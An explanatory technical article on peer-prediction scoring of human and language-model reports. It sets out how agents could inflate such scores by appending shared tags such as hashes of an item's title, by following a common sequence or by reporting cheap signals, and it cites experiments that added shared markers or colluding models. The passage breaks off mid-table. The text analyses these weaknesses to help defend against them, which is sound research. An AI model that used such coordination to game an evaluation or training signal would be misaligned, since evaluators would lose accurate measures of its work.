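# How agents could inflate correlation-based scores through shared noise or hidden signals

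## Scoring reports by comparing them with other reports

A correlation-based score rates an agent's reports by how they vary with other agents' reports from item to item, and it needs no answer key. The agent may be a student marking essays, a referee reviewing a paper, or a language model answering a question. The item is the essay, paper or question, and the report is what the agent submits about it. Economists and computer scientists use the term *peer prediction* for methods that reward a report based on its relation to a peer's report. They developed these methods for people in the early 2000s. Since 2024, several groups have applied them to language models, to rank the models and sometimes to train them.

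Comparing reports is useful because if two agents read the same essay separately and their reports match more closely than chance allows, something in the essay probably caused the match. This inference fails when the agents have something else in common. For instance, two models could each derive the same arbitrary number from an essay's title and base their verdicts on it. That number is *shared noise*, a variable that differs from item to item, is available to several agents, and is unrelated to quality. Reports based on shared noise match as well as reports based on careful reading. Agents that gain from a high score could therefore raise it with shared noise, or with signals hidden inside the reports. How much they could raise it depends on how the scores work.

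### Why score without an answer key

Most schemes for rewarding accuracy compare a report with the facts once they are known. For example, a forecaster's probability of rain can be compared with the next day's weather. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists situations where this is impossible. A product's "quality" may have no objective measure. The facts may exist but stay private, as when only a machine's owners see it break down. The outcome may depend on the report, since an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make the outcome agree with a bad rating. Or the outcome may come too late to motivate anyone now.

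Peer grading is a common case. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, had in mind online courses with hundreds of thousands of students, who mark each other's assignments because no staff could mark them all. Reviews of research papers raise a similar difficulty. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that length and good grammar no longer separate a careful referee from a careless one, because a language model can now write a fluent review that contains little insight.

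The evaluator of an AI system may know less than the system does. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) want to prepare for this case in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, because a model that is stronger than its judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Other people could judge the reports, but then somebody would have to motivate the judges, which is the same problem again. A language model is a cheaper judge, but it is easily manipulated. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, found that adding the same fixed sentences to every response significantly raised the marks that GPT-4o gave.

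### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to score reports without an answer key is to give an agent a point whenever its report matches a peer's report on the same item. Suppose Anna and Ben each read a pile of essays and say whether each one deserves to pass. Half of them do. Each reader is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of the essays. If they instead write "yes" for every essay without reading any, they agree on 100% and get the highest possible score, even though their reports contain no information about the essays.

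It also discourages honesty in people who aren't trying to collude. Miller and colleagues give the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she earns money for matching the next buyer's report, she will report a good experience.

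Their remedy was to score predictions instead of matches. The scorer uses a buyer's report to calculate the probability of each possible report from another buyer, then pays the first buyer according to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the other buyer's actual report. After a bad experience, an honest report now has an expected payment of −0.69 and a false one −0.75, so a buyer does best by reporting honestly if the other buyer does too.

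But buyers can score higher than they would by being honest if they all report a good experience whatever happened. The scorer still predicts "good" with probability 0.71, so each buyer scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest buyers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe such uninformative equilibria as the long-standing weakness of the approach. They cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two agents report only their verdicts on a single yes/no task, any mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff.

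The method of Miller and colleagues also requires the scorer to know all these probabilities beforehand. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If 30% say yes and the average forecast was 20%, "yes" scores well even though most people said no. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about others, and so expect the population to underestimate how common that opinion is. The original guarantee assumes an infinite number of respondents, whereas a paper may have only two referees.

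Dasgupta and Ghosh found a repair that needs neither forecasts nor prior knowledge, only several items. They subtract the agreement that one would expect anyway from how often each agent says yes. If Anna says yes on a fraction *a* of her other essays and Ben on a fraction *b* of his, her score for an essay that both of them marked is

(1 if the verdicts match, otherwise 0) − (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

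Shnayder and colleagues describe the smallest version of the rule, which needs three essays. Anna and Ben both mark essay 1, Anna also marks essay 2, and Ben marks essay 3. Anna gains a point if the two verdicts on essay 1 match, and loses a point if her verdict on essay 2 matches Ben's verdict on essay 3.

Honest readers in the running example agree 82% of the time on the same essay and 50% of the time across different essays, so their average score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Readers who always say yes agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and score 0. Readers who toss a coin also score 0, because their verdicts match no more often on the same essay than on different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that under this rule full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives agents a higher score. They assumed that agents do not know who their co-raters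 are, which rules out collusion.

Counting exact matches works for yes-or-no reports but can go wrong on a longer scale. If one reader gives an essay 4 out of 5, a colleague is more likely to have given it 4, and perhaps also more likely to have given it 5. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform did not meet the condition under which exact matching is safe. Their alternative starts from a table with one entry for every pair of grades. Each entry is how often the pair occurs on the same essay, minus how often it would be expected to occur if the two readers graded independently. Any pair with a positive entry counts as agreement. This table is close to a general measure of shared information.

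### Measures of shared information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) showed that the methods of Miller and colleagues, Prelec, and Dasgupta and Ghosh all fit one scheme, in which each agent's reward is the mutual information between its reports and a peer's.

The definition begins with entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain one is about a variable X:

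H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair yes/no verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. A verdict that is always yes has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to find out. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one variable lowers the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent.

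For Anna and Ben, the sum has four terms. The middle column below gives p(x,y), how often each pair of verdicts occurs when both come from the same essay. The last column gives p(x)p(y), how often the pair occurs when Anna's verdict comes from one essay and Ben's from another.

| Anna, Ben | Same essay | Different essays |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| yes, no | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| no, yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
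| no, no | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Ben's verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty before anyone sees Anna's. Once hers is known, the chance that his matches is 82%, which leaves an entropy of 0.68 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.32 bits. The logarithm for a single essay is called pointwise mutual information. It is log₂(0.41/0.25) = 0.71 bits when the verdicts match and log₂(0.09/0.25) = −1.47 bits when they don't. Weighted by 82% and 18%, these values again average 0.32 bits.

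Shannon's logarithm is one choice among many. The general form is f-mutual information,

I_f(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y) f( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio inside compares how often two reports occur together on one item with how often they would meet by chance, and f sets how heavily departures from 1 count. With f(t) = t log₂ t the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With f(t) = ½|t − 1| it gives TVD mutual information, named after the total variation distance between two distributions:

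TVD(X;Y) = ½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x) p(y)|

TVD mutual information measures how well someone could tell whether two verdicts came from the same essay. If a pair is equally likely to come from one essay or from two, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + TVD). In the table every row differs by 0.16, so TVD mutual information is ½ × 0.64 = 0.32, and the best guesser is right 66% of the time. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the ½, which would make the figure 0.64.) The value equals Dasgupta and Ghosh's 0.82 − 0.50, as it always does when each report is equally likely to be yes or no and the two agree more often than not. It also equals the mutual information in bits, but only because these readers happen to be right 90% of the time. For readers who are right 80% of the time, mutual information is 0.10 bits and TVD mutual information is 0.18.

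Constant reports score 0 on both measures, because p(yes, yes) = 1 and p(yes) × p(yes) = 1.

Shannon mutual information has no fixed upper limit, because two identical reports can share more bits when there are more distinct reports to choose from. TVD mutual information never exceeds 1, and for fair yes/no reports it never exceeds 0.5. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, prefer the bounded measure because of limits on what a sample can certify. They proved that without assumptions about how reports are distributed, the most Shannon mutual information that anyone can certify grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The corresponding limit for TVD mutual information quickly approaches that measure's maximum as the sample grows.

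A scorer may also want to know what two reports share beyond some third variable Z that both agents could see. Conditional mutual information answers this by calculating mutual information separately among the items with each value of Z, and averaging:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y|Z = z)

If Z is the abstract of a paper, this is the information two reviews share beyond what the abstract reveals. If Z is the true answer in the running example, the result is 0. For example, among essays that deserve a pass, Ben is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not Anna does. All 0.32 bits therefore come from both verdicts depending on the true answer, so the scorer can treat them as a sign of careful reading. But this relies on the assumption that Anna's and Ben's errors are independent, which a scorer who sees only the verdicts can't check.

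Kong and Schoenebeck proved that an agent cannot raise its expected payment by distorting its own signal, provided the measure has the right mathematical property. However, this guarantee does not rule out swapping the meanings of the answers. If Anna writes "no" for every essay she thinks deserves a pass and "yes" for the rest, her verdicts carry exactly as much information about Ben's as her honest verdicts would. Kong and Schoenebeck showed that a truthful mechanism with no prior knowledge of the agents' signals cannot, in general, pay strictly more for honest reports than for consistently relabelled ones.

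### Applying the scores to text

A scorer can fill in the table by counting when reports are yes/no verdicts. Written reviews of a paper can't be counted this way because no two have the same wording, so recent methods use a language model in place of the table.

One way to measure the mutual information between Anna's and Ben's reports is to test how much hers helps predict his. Suppose someone forecasts Ben's report first without Anna's report and then with it, and scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what Ben wrote. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, if the probabilities are correct, the average improvement in score equals the mutual information. A language model can supply the probabilities because it assigns one to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in any text, and their product is the probability of the whole text.

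Lu and colleagues built the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) on this principle. It scores a review by how well a language model can predict a second review of the same item after reading the first. A variant, GSPPM, scores how much more the review helps that prediction than a synopsis of the item does, so repeating the abstract adds little to the score. In both, a language model first rewrites and summarises the reviews to even out their style. They tested the mechanisms on conference reviews and Yelp customer reviews, and intend the scores for assessing human reviewers and, after rescaling, for paying them.

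GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, comes from an overlapping group of researchers and differs by one subtraction. It takes the log-probability of the reference review given the candidate review, subtracts the log-probability of the reference review alone, and averages the result over all items. The subtraction doesn't change a reviewer's incentives, because the candidate review can't affect the subtracted term. Without it, though, a candidate review would score well merely because the reference review was predictable. Xu and colleagues keep the rewriting step because style and topic would otherwise add to the measured information, and they offer a version called GEM-S that conditions on the abstract. They use GEM only for evaluation, in a benchmark that ranks language models by how informative their reviews of papers are.

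Qiu and colleagues apply the same gain in log-probability to answers to questions. Each participating model serves in turn as the source, whose answer is under evaluation, and as the target, whose answer is to be predicted. A separate model, the expert, supplies the probabilities. The source's score rises by

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

and the total runs over all targets and experts. The expert can be far weaker than the participants; the smallest had 0.135 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues use the scores to rank models and also to train them. For each question they pair the answer that scored highest with the one that scored lowest, and they feed about 120,000 such pairs to direct preference optimization, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer of each pair. The participants in that experiment were four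 copies of one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Scores of this type do not automatically give constant reports a zero. A predictor with the right probabilities for honest readers gives Ben's "yes" a probability of 0.5 before seeing Anna's report and 0.82 after seeing a "yes" from her. If both always write "yes", each earns log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.71 bits per essay, more than twice the honest average. The reward disappears only when the predictor's baseline reflects what these two agents write. The theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper ensures this by treating the experts as players who earn more for accurate probabilities. A fixed language model does not adjust its baseline this way unless someone shows it the agents' other reports.

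The other route asks a language model to tell pairs apart. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, had shown that every f-mutual information equals the score of the best possible procedure for distinguishing same-item pairs of reports from shuffled pairs. A worse procedure can only underestimate it, apart from sampling error. Robertson and Koyejo turn this into a prompt. Their critic, the model GPT-4o-mini, reads two responses and judges whether they show signs of coming from the same source. The true positive rate is the share of same-source pairs that it recognises as such, the true negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it rejects, and the estimate of TVD mutual information is

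true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

A critic that answers "same essay" whenever Anna's and Ben's verdicts match is right on 82% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, which gives a score of 0.82 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.32. Constant reports score 0 with any critic, because real and shuffled pairs then look identical, and the critic answers "same essay" equally often for both.

Robertson and Koyejo use the score to evaluate translations, summaries and reviews of papers, not to train models. They advise against ranking systems by it alone, because it measures what a response shares with its peers, not whether the response is correct. For example, the critic is prompted to look for shared details, similar topics and overlaps that would be unlikely between different sources, without requiring that these bear on the paper's merits.

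## Why altering one's own report cannot raise the score, and why shared noise can

Suppose Anna knows how the score works and wants a higher one. After reading an essay, she can report her verdict honestly, flip it, add random errors to it or withhold part of it. None of these alterations gives her a higher score on average than honesty does, whatever Ben reports. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, the theorem in information theory that altering a signal without new input cannot increase its information about anything else. Shared noise is new input, so the theorem does not rule out a higher score from it.

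### The proof

Write X for Anna's own judgement of an essay, which peer prediction theorists call her *signal*. Write R for the report she makes of it and Y for whatever Ben reports about the same essay. Her strategy is a rule that turns each possible signal into a report, perhaps with the help of a private coin. Since R depends only on X and on Anna's private coin, it adds nothing about Y for someone who already knows X:

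I(R;Y|X) = 0

Now count the information that X and R together carry about Y. One can start with either variable and then add what the other contributes:

I(X,R;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(R;Y|X)

I(X,R;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(X;Y|R)

The last term of the first line is zero, so

I(R;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|R)

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so Anna's report cannot share more information with Ben's report than her signal does. The subtracted term is the information about Ben's report that is in her signal but missing from her report. It is zero if one can work out X from R, as when she consistently swaps "yes" and "no". If she flips her verdict at random on a fifth of the essays, she and Ben agree on 69% of essays instead of 82%, and their mutual information falls from 0.32 bits to 0.11.

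This argument uses a property of Shannon's logarithm, so the other measures need a different argument. For TVD mutual information, consider a guesser who uses Anna's altered verdicts to tell same-essay pairs from different-essay pairs. Given her original verdicts instead, the guesser could apply the same alteration and do equally well, so the originals are at least as good. Kong and Schoenebeck prove the general case in a similar way. An f-mutual information is a distance between the same-essay distribution and the different-essay distribution. Anna's alteration acts on both distributions in the same way, which cannot increase the distance between them.

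### From the inequality to honest reporting

Nothing in the proof depends on how Ben arrived at Y, as long as he cannot see Anna's private coin. He may be honest, careless or contrary, and Anna still does best by reporting X. Theorists call this property dominant truthfulness. Applying the inequality a second time, to Ben's strategy, gives

I(Anna's report; Ben's report) ≤ I(Anna's signal; Ben's report) ≤ I(Anna's signal; Ben's signal)

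If two agents each alter their own reports, neither can score higher than if both had reported honestly. An agent who garbles its reports can only lower its own score and its peer's.

Kong and Schoenebeck extend the result to agents who find reading tedious. They assume that an agent either makes the effort and receives a signal, or makes none and receives a useless signal that is independent of everyone else's. An idle agent then earns zero. An agent who reads a third of the essays earns at most a third of the full payment, so if the full payment is worth the effort, reading everything is the best choice. The independence assumption is essential, because two idle agents whose useless signals happened to coincide would not earn zero.

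A real scorer has only a finite pile of reports and must estimate the mutual information from it. Agents respond to the payment they expect, so if the estimate is biased, some alteration might become profitable after all. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, asked how many pairs of reports one needs for an unbiased estimate of a measure that obeys the inequality and gives independent reports zero. For Shannon's measure no finite number is enough. For yes/no reports the minimum is four pairs, and with four or five pairs only one measure qualifies, apart from changes of scale. It is determinant mutual information (DMI), which comes from the determinant of the table of report pairs:

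p(yes,yes) × p(no,no) − p(yes,no) × p(no,yes)

For Anna and Ben this is 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16, and the DMI mechanism pays in proportion to its square. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule manages with three essays because they assume that readers' verdicts agree more often than chance.)

### What the proof assumes

The step I(R;Y|X) = 0 relies on the first premise, that Anna puts nothing into her report that Ben also has, apart from what is in her signal. She can randomize her report with a private coin and the step still holds, but if Ben can see the coin too, R can help predict Y even for someone who knows X.

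Robertson and Koyejo state this premise. Their guarantee covers strategies that process only the agent's own signal, with "no shared coins", and they concede that the link between resisting manipulation and producing good reports can fail when agents add shared but unhelpful overlap. Other papers include the premise in their definition of a strategy, where it is easy to miss. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) defines the agents' strategies as a collection of independent random mappings, one for each agent and item. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves its guarantee for "memoryless" agents, who apply one fixed rule separately to every item. In the theorem behind Qiu and colleagues' method for training language models, a dishonest model can deviate only by replacing its answer with a function of that answer.

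Aznag and colleagues write the table of reports as a product of three matrices: Anna's alteration, the table of honest signals, and Ben's alteration. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and the determinant of an alteration has an absolute value of at most 1. Anna and Ben therefore can't raise the score above its starting value of 0.16.

Now suppose the agents both see a coin tossed afresh for each essay, and both write "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. Either instruction alone produces constant reports, which score zero. Together they produce a table with 0.5 for "yes, yes", 0.5 for "no, no" and zero elsewhere, and its determinant is 0.25. No pair of separate alterations could have produced this table. The coin lets the agents switch between alterations together, and the data processing inequality does not limit what they gain by doing so.

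The second premise is that X contains only what the scorer wants to know. The proof works for any X and doesn't use this premise, but we need the premise to conclude that a truthful report of X is also a good report on the essay.

### Adding shared noise to an honest report

Let S be a variable that is independent of both readers' signals, such as a random number that Anna and Ben both receive with each essay. Suppose they report their honest verdicts and both append S. By the definition of mutual information, their score is

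I(X,S;Y,S) = H(Y,S) − H(Y,S|X,S)

Because S is independent of the verdicts, H(Y,S) is H(Y) + H(S). In the second term, Anna's report already contains S, so there is no uncertainty left about Ben's copy of it. All that remains is the uncertainty about his verdict, H(Y|X). Therefore

I(X,S;Y,S) = H(Y) + H(S) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) + H(S)

The score is the old mutual information plus the full entropy of the noise S. No other use of S can give a higher score, because the data processing inequality applies again if we treat the pair (X,S) as Anna's signal and (Y,S) as Ben's.

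If Anna appends S and Ben does not, the result is different:

I(X,S;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(S;Y|X) = I(X;Y)

Her tag tells nobody anything about Ben's verdict, so she gains nothing.

The next table shows the effect of tags of different lengths when both agents append them. A tag of *k* bits takes each of its 2^*k* values equally often. The careful readers are right 90% of the time, as in the running example. The guessers decide each verdict by tossing private coins.

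| Length of shared tag | Mutual information, careful readers | Mutual information, guessers | TVD, careful readers | TVD, guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 bit | 1.32 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 bits | 2.32 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 bits | 4.32 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 8 bits | 8.32 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

An 8-bit tag, which fits into a single typed character, raises careful readers' Shannon mutual information from 0.32 bits to 8.32. If guessers use the tag too, careful readers still score 0.32 bits more than they do. But guessers who use the tag score 8 bits, which is 25 times as much as careful readers who don't use it.

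TVD mutual information cannot exceed 1, so the tag inflates it less, but the tag also stops it from distinguishing good readers from bad ones. The score depends on how well the best possible guesser can tell whether two reports are about the same essay. With an 8-bit tag, reports on the same essay always have matching tags, and reports on different essays match once in 256 times. A match is such strong evidence of a common essay that the guesser's answer stays the same even when the verdicts disagree. The true positive rate is 1 and the true negative rate is 255/256, so the score is 1 + 255/256 − 1 = 0.996 however well or badly the agents read. A two-bit tag is already enough to make the score independent of reading quality. With a one-bit tag, half of the different-essay pairs match by accident, so the verdicts still affect the guess, and careful readers score slightly higher.

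### Replacing the report

A yes/no report can't hold a tag as well as a verdict, so the agents can use a shared coin only by reporting its result instead of their verdicts. If they flip it for each essay, they always agree, and each report is equally likely to be yes or no. Their mutual information is then the coin's entropy, 1 bit, compared with 0.32 bits for honest readers. Their TVD mutual information is 0.5, compared with 0.32. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also gives 0.5, because the agents agree on 100% of shared essays and on 50% of different ones.

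Reports that consist of coin tosses are worse for the scorer than tagged reports. The scorer can delete the tags and recover the honest verdicts, but the coin tosses contain no information about the essays.

Anna and Ben may also mix the two kinds of report. Suppose they use their shared noise to pick half of the essays at random, report the coin's result on those, and report honestly on the rest. They then agree on 91% of essays and earn 0.56 bits. Using the coin on more essays therefore raises their score if they do it together, and a person checking the verdicts in this example would find about 70% of them right.

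### One agent deviating, and two

Whether shared noise pays depends on how many agents use it:

| Who uses the shared noise | Append an 8-bit tag | Replace the verdict with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| one of them | 0.32 | 0 |
| both | 8.32 | 1 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in both columns, since neither agent can raise the score by deviating alone. An agent who deviates alone loses the whole score with the coin but loses nothing with the tag. So, as far as the score is concerned, Anna has no reason to leave the tag off, and a strong reason to add it if there is any chance that Ben will. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to use the noise, and the score is higher when they do.

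Let *q* be the probability that Ben follows the coin throughout the pile. Anna scores *q* bits on average if she follows it too, and 0.32 × (1 − *q*) if she reports honestly, so she does better with the coin once *q* exceeds 24%, or somewhat less if reading the essays takes effort. Kong and Schoenebeck observe that an agent who expects enough of its peers to work and tell the truth will do the same. The expectation that peers will follow a coin is self-confirming in the same way.

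In a larger group, just a few agents can change the ranking. Suppose that each of ten readers is scored against a random peer, and that three of them share an 8-bit tag. Each of the three has a 2/9 chance of being scored against another reader with the tag, so their average score is 0.32 + 8 × 2/9 = 2.10 bits, while the other seven stay at 0.32.

Many published guarantees apply only when a single agent deviates from truthful reporting. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the usual guarantee about average scores so that it also holds for agents who care about, for example, passing a threshold. But the analysis covers what one agent can gain while the other tells the truth, so the result does not apply to two agents who deviate together.

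Other theorems also cover agents who meet beforehand and choose their strategies together. By Qiu and colleagues' theorem, honesty scores highest of all equilibria, and in Shnayder and colleagues' terminology a mechanism is "informed truthful" only if no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty. In the older literature, *collusion* often means just this kind of joint planning. For example, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes work by Jurca and Faltings in which agents coordinate before they receive their signals, to select the equilibrium with the highest payoff. Such a plan is harmless under a mutual information score if, once the reading begins, each agent works from its own signal alone. The theorems' guarantees fail when the plan refers to something both agents will see for each item.

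*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) gives an example in which the shared variable is the order of the items. The smallest version of the DMI mechanism uses four items in two blocks of two. For each block, the scorer counts how often each pair of reports occurs and takes the determinant of that table, then multiplies the two determinants. Suppose both readers see the same signal on each item, H (high) or L (low) with equal probability. If they report honestly, a block's determinant is 1 when the block contains one H and one L, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Their expected payment is ½ × ½ = ¼. If they ignore the items and both write H, L, H, L, each determinant is 1 and they receive 1 every time.

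They need no coin for this and exchange no messages while they work. Again, it helps only if both agents do it. If one follows the sequence while the other is honest, the average payment is 0. Frongillo also proves that when the peers apply the same rule to every item, honesty remains a best response even for an agent who looks through the whole batch before answering.

Shuffling the items stops this trick. Shnayder and colleagues' proof requires each agent to receive the items in its own random order, which they describe as preventing coordination. Anna's second item may then be Ben's fourth, so the sequence no longer lines up. But shuffling breaks only the link between an item and its position in the list. If Anna and Ben base their verdicts on the number of letters in an essay's title, they will agree in whatever order the essays arrive. Shnayder and colleagues and Kong and Schoenebeck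 exclude this by assuming that nothing distinguishes one item from another except the agents' signals, which suits an abstract task but not real essays with titles.

### What makes noise count

Shared noise raises the score only if it varies from item to item, reaches both agents, and is legible to the critic.

The shared signal S has to vary because the gain equals its entropy, H(S). If Anna and Ben end every report with the same password, its entropy is zero. The password appears in shuffled pairs as often as in real ones, so it doesn't help tell them apart. (An imperfect critic may still react to it, and in Robertson and Koyejo's experiments fixed padding slightly raised some estimated scores.) A one-bit flag that has the same value on nine essays out of ten adds 0.47 bits, less than half as much as one that splits the essays evenly. A number that changes only once a day raises the score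 if the scorer compares reports across days, but not if all the shuffled pairs come from a single day. With 100 essays, no tag can add more than log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, because a tag with that much entropy already identifies each essay uniquely.

The noise must reach both agents, but their copies don't have to be perfect. If Anna's version is S₁ and Ben's is S₂, the gain is I(S₁;S₂). For example, a shared coin flip that Ben misreads a tenth of the time still adds 0.53 bits when each appends what they read. The two tags don't have to look alike either. If Anna writes the shared number in digits and Ben writes it in Roman numerals, the mutual information is the same as if both used digits.

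However, the score does not rise if the critic fails to recognise the match, which is consistent with Schoenebeck and Yu's result that a weaker critic underestimates. A critic that uses only the verdicts gives Anna and Ben 0.32 whether or not they tag their reports. When the critic is a language model that predicts Ben's text, a matching tag raises the score because the model can copy it from Anna's report. If the model gives Ben's tag a probability of 1/256 before reading Anna's report and close to 1 afterwards, the gain is close to log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If Ben had encoded his copy of the tag by a secret rule, Anna's copy would improve the prediction little or not at all.

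So agents who want a higher score cannot hide their shared noise from the critic, though they can hide it from a person who reads the reports. Schoenebeck and Yu note that honest agents would rather help the scorer learn the ideal way of comparing reports than mislead it, because they are paid most when the scorer has learned it well. Agents who share noise have the same incentive. If the scorer trains its critic on their past reports, the critic can also learn an odd regularity in those reports.

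The easiest source of shared noise is the item itself. A *hash function* turns any text into a short string that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If Anna and Ben both append a hash of the essay's title, shortened to 8 bits, their tags vary across essays, match on the same essay, and are unrelated to its merits. Robertson and Koyejo used such short hashes in two of their tests. The agents must agree on the rule beforehand, but they can then produce matching tags in separate rooms without communicating about any particular essay.

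### When the signal contains more than quality

Whether the hash violates the first premise depends on how we define X. If X is Anna's verdict, the title is an extra input that she shares with Ben, and the premise fails. If X is everything she saw on the page, including the title, she is only processing her own signal, so the premise and the data processing inequality both hold.

The inequality still holds, but it now constrains verdicts very little. It compares each report with a complete account of the signal. If the signal is the whole page, that account is a copy of the essay, and two readers who both submitted copies would share all the information in its text. An honest verdict, which scores 0.32 bits, and a hash, which scores 8, are both small extracts from the page. Neither can outscore the full copy, but the inequality does not determine which of the two scores higher.

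Robertson and Koyejo discuss but do not test a related attack, in which an agent would include as much source-specific detail as possible, whether or not it is useful. They place this attack outside the class of strategies that their theorem covers, and they note that the cap on TVD mutual information does not prevent such an agent from moving up the ranking. Under the wider description of the signal, however, the attack is within the class, because an agent that lists every name, date and section heading in a paper is reporting its signal more completely. The theorem then implies that the attack cannot lower the agent's score.

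If reports could be any length, the scorer might accept irrelevant information and pick out the useful part. A length limit forces the agents to choose what to report. Suppose Anna and Ben each notice whether an essay deserves to pass and whether it is longer than five pages. They agree 82% of the time on the first and always on the second. Suppose also that half of the essays are long and that length is unrelated to merit. Reporting both facts earns 1.32 bits. If the form has room for only one yes/no answer, reporting merit earns 0.32 bits and reporting length earns 1 bit. Length is a *cheap signal*, one that is easy to observe and of no interest to the scorer.

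In general, an agent with limited space scores highest by reporting the part of its signal that best predicts the other reports. This can lead it to leave out what the scorer most needs to know. Suppose Anna is the only referee who can see that a proof in a paper is wrong, and the mistake doesn't affect what Ben writes. Her remark about it shares no information with his review, so it adds nothing to her score. She would score higher by using the space for a sentence about the paper's topic, which Ben will also mention.

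## Experiments that added shared markers or colluding models

Robertson and Koyejo ran the experiment most similar to the tagged reports in the last section. They collected good and bad reports by language models, checked that correlation-based scores separated the two, and then altered the surface of the reports, in one case by adding markers derived from the item. Qiu and colleagues increased the number of dishonest models in the group without altering the reports.

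### Good and bad reports in ten domains

Robertson and Koyejo's reports came from ten domains: two collections of German sentences to translate, seven collections of texts to summarise, and 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. One model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote almost all of the reports, following 29 or 30 instructions in each domain. About half of the instructions asked for good-faith work, sometimes in an odd style such as poetry or bureaucratic language. The others asked for distortion or minimal effort. One asked for a news summary with subtly changed numbers and outcomes, and another asked for three bullet points of at most five words each.

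The experiment compared three scores. For the TVD score, GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic. The entropy-difference estimate, H(A) − H(A|B), used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to measure how much easier report A is to predict given report B. The third score, a version of GPPM, added log Pr(A|B) and log Pr(B|A) without subtracting a baseline.

Robertson and Koyejo used an effect size, Cohen's d, to measure how well a score separates good-faith agents from problematic ones. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in within-group standard deviations. Before any tampering, all three scores passed the threshold of 0.5 in all ten domains. The average effect size was 5.20 for TVD, 2.70 for GPPM and 1.87 for the entropy difference. Paper reviews were the hardest case, with effect sizes of 1.82, 0.73 and 0.68, respectively.

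TVD worked less well in some cases than these averages suggest. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, faithful summaries had a TVD score of 0.70 and summaries with altered facts scored only 0.37. But summaries that hinted at an invented conspiracy scored 0.62, almost as high as the human-written reference summaries (0.64). A summary can add a falsehood and still share its other details with the other summaries.

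### Four changes to the surface

Robertson and Koyejo report the effects of tampering for one domain, summaries of stories from TIFU, a Reddit forum where people describe their own blunders. They made four changes, each meant to preserve meaning. Case flipping changes capital and small letters by a fixed rule. Format standardization gives every report the same layout. Constant padding adds fixed text unrelated to the content. Pattern injection most resembles a shared tag because it adds markers derived from the item.

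Robertson and Koyejo do not state outright whether both reports in a pair carried the change, but they describe the patterns as "consistent among the agents", which suggests that they treated good and bad agents alike.

The table gives the change in each average score and the effect size that remained. The three scores have different scales, so the rises can't be compared across columns.

| Change | TVD score | TVD effect size | Entropy-difference score | Entropy-difference effect size | GPPM score | GPPM effect size |
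|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 7.24 | – | 2.52 | – | 3.76 |
| case flipping | +0.07 | 5.0 | −0.03 | 1.3 | −0.01 | 3.2 |
| format standardization | +0.08 | 5.9 | +0.45 | 0.4 | +0.23 | 3.9 |
| constant padding | +0.03 | 6.8 | +0.20 | 1.1 | +0.08 | 3.5 |
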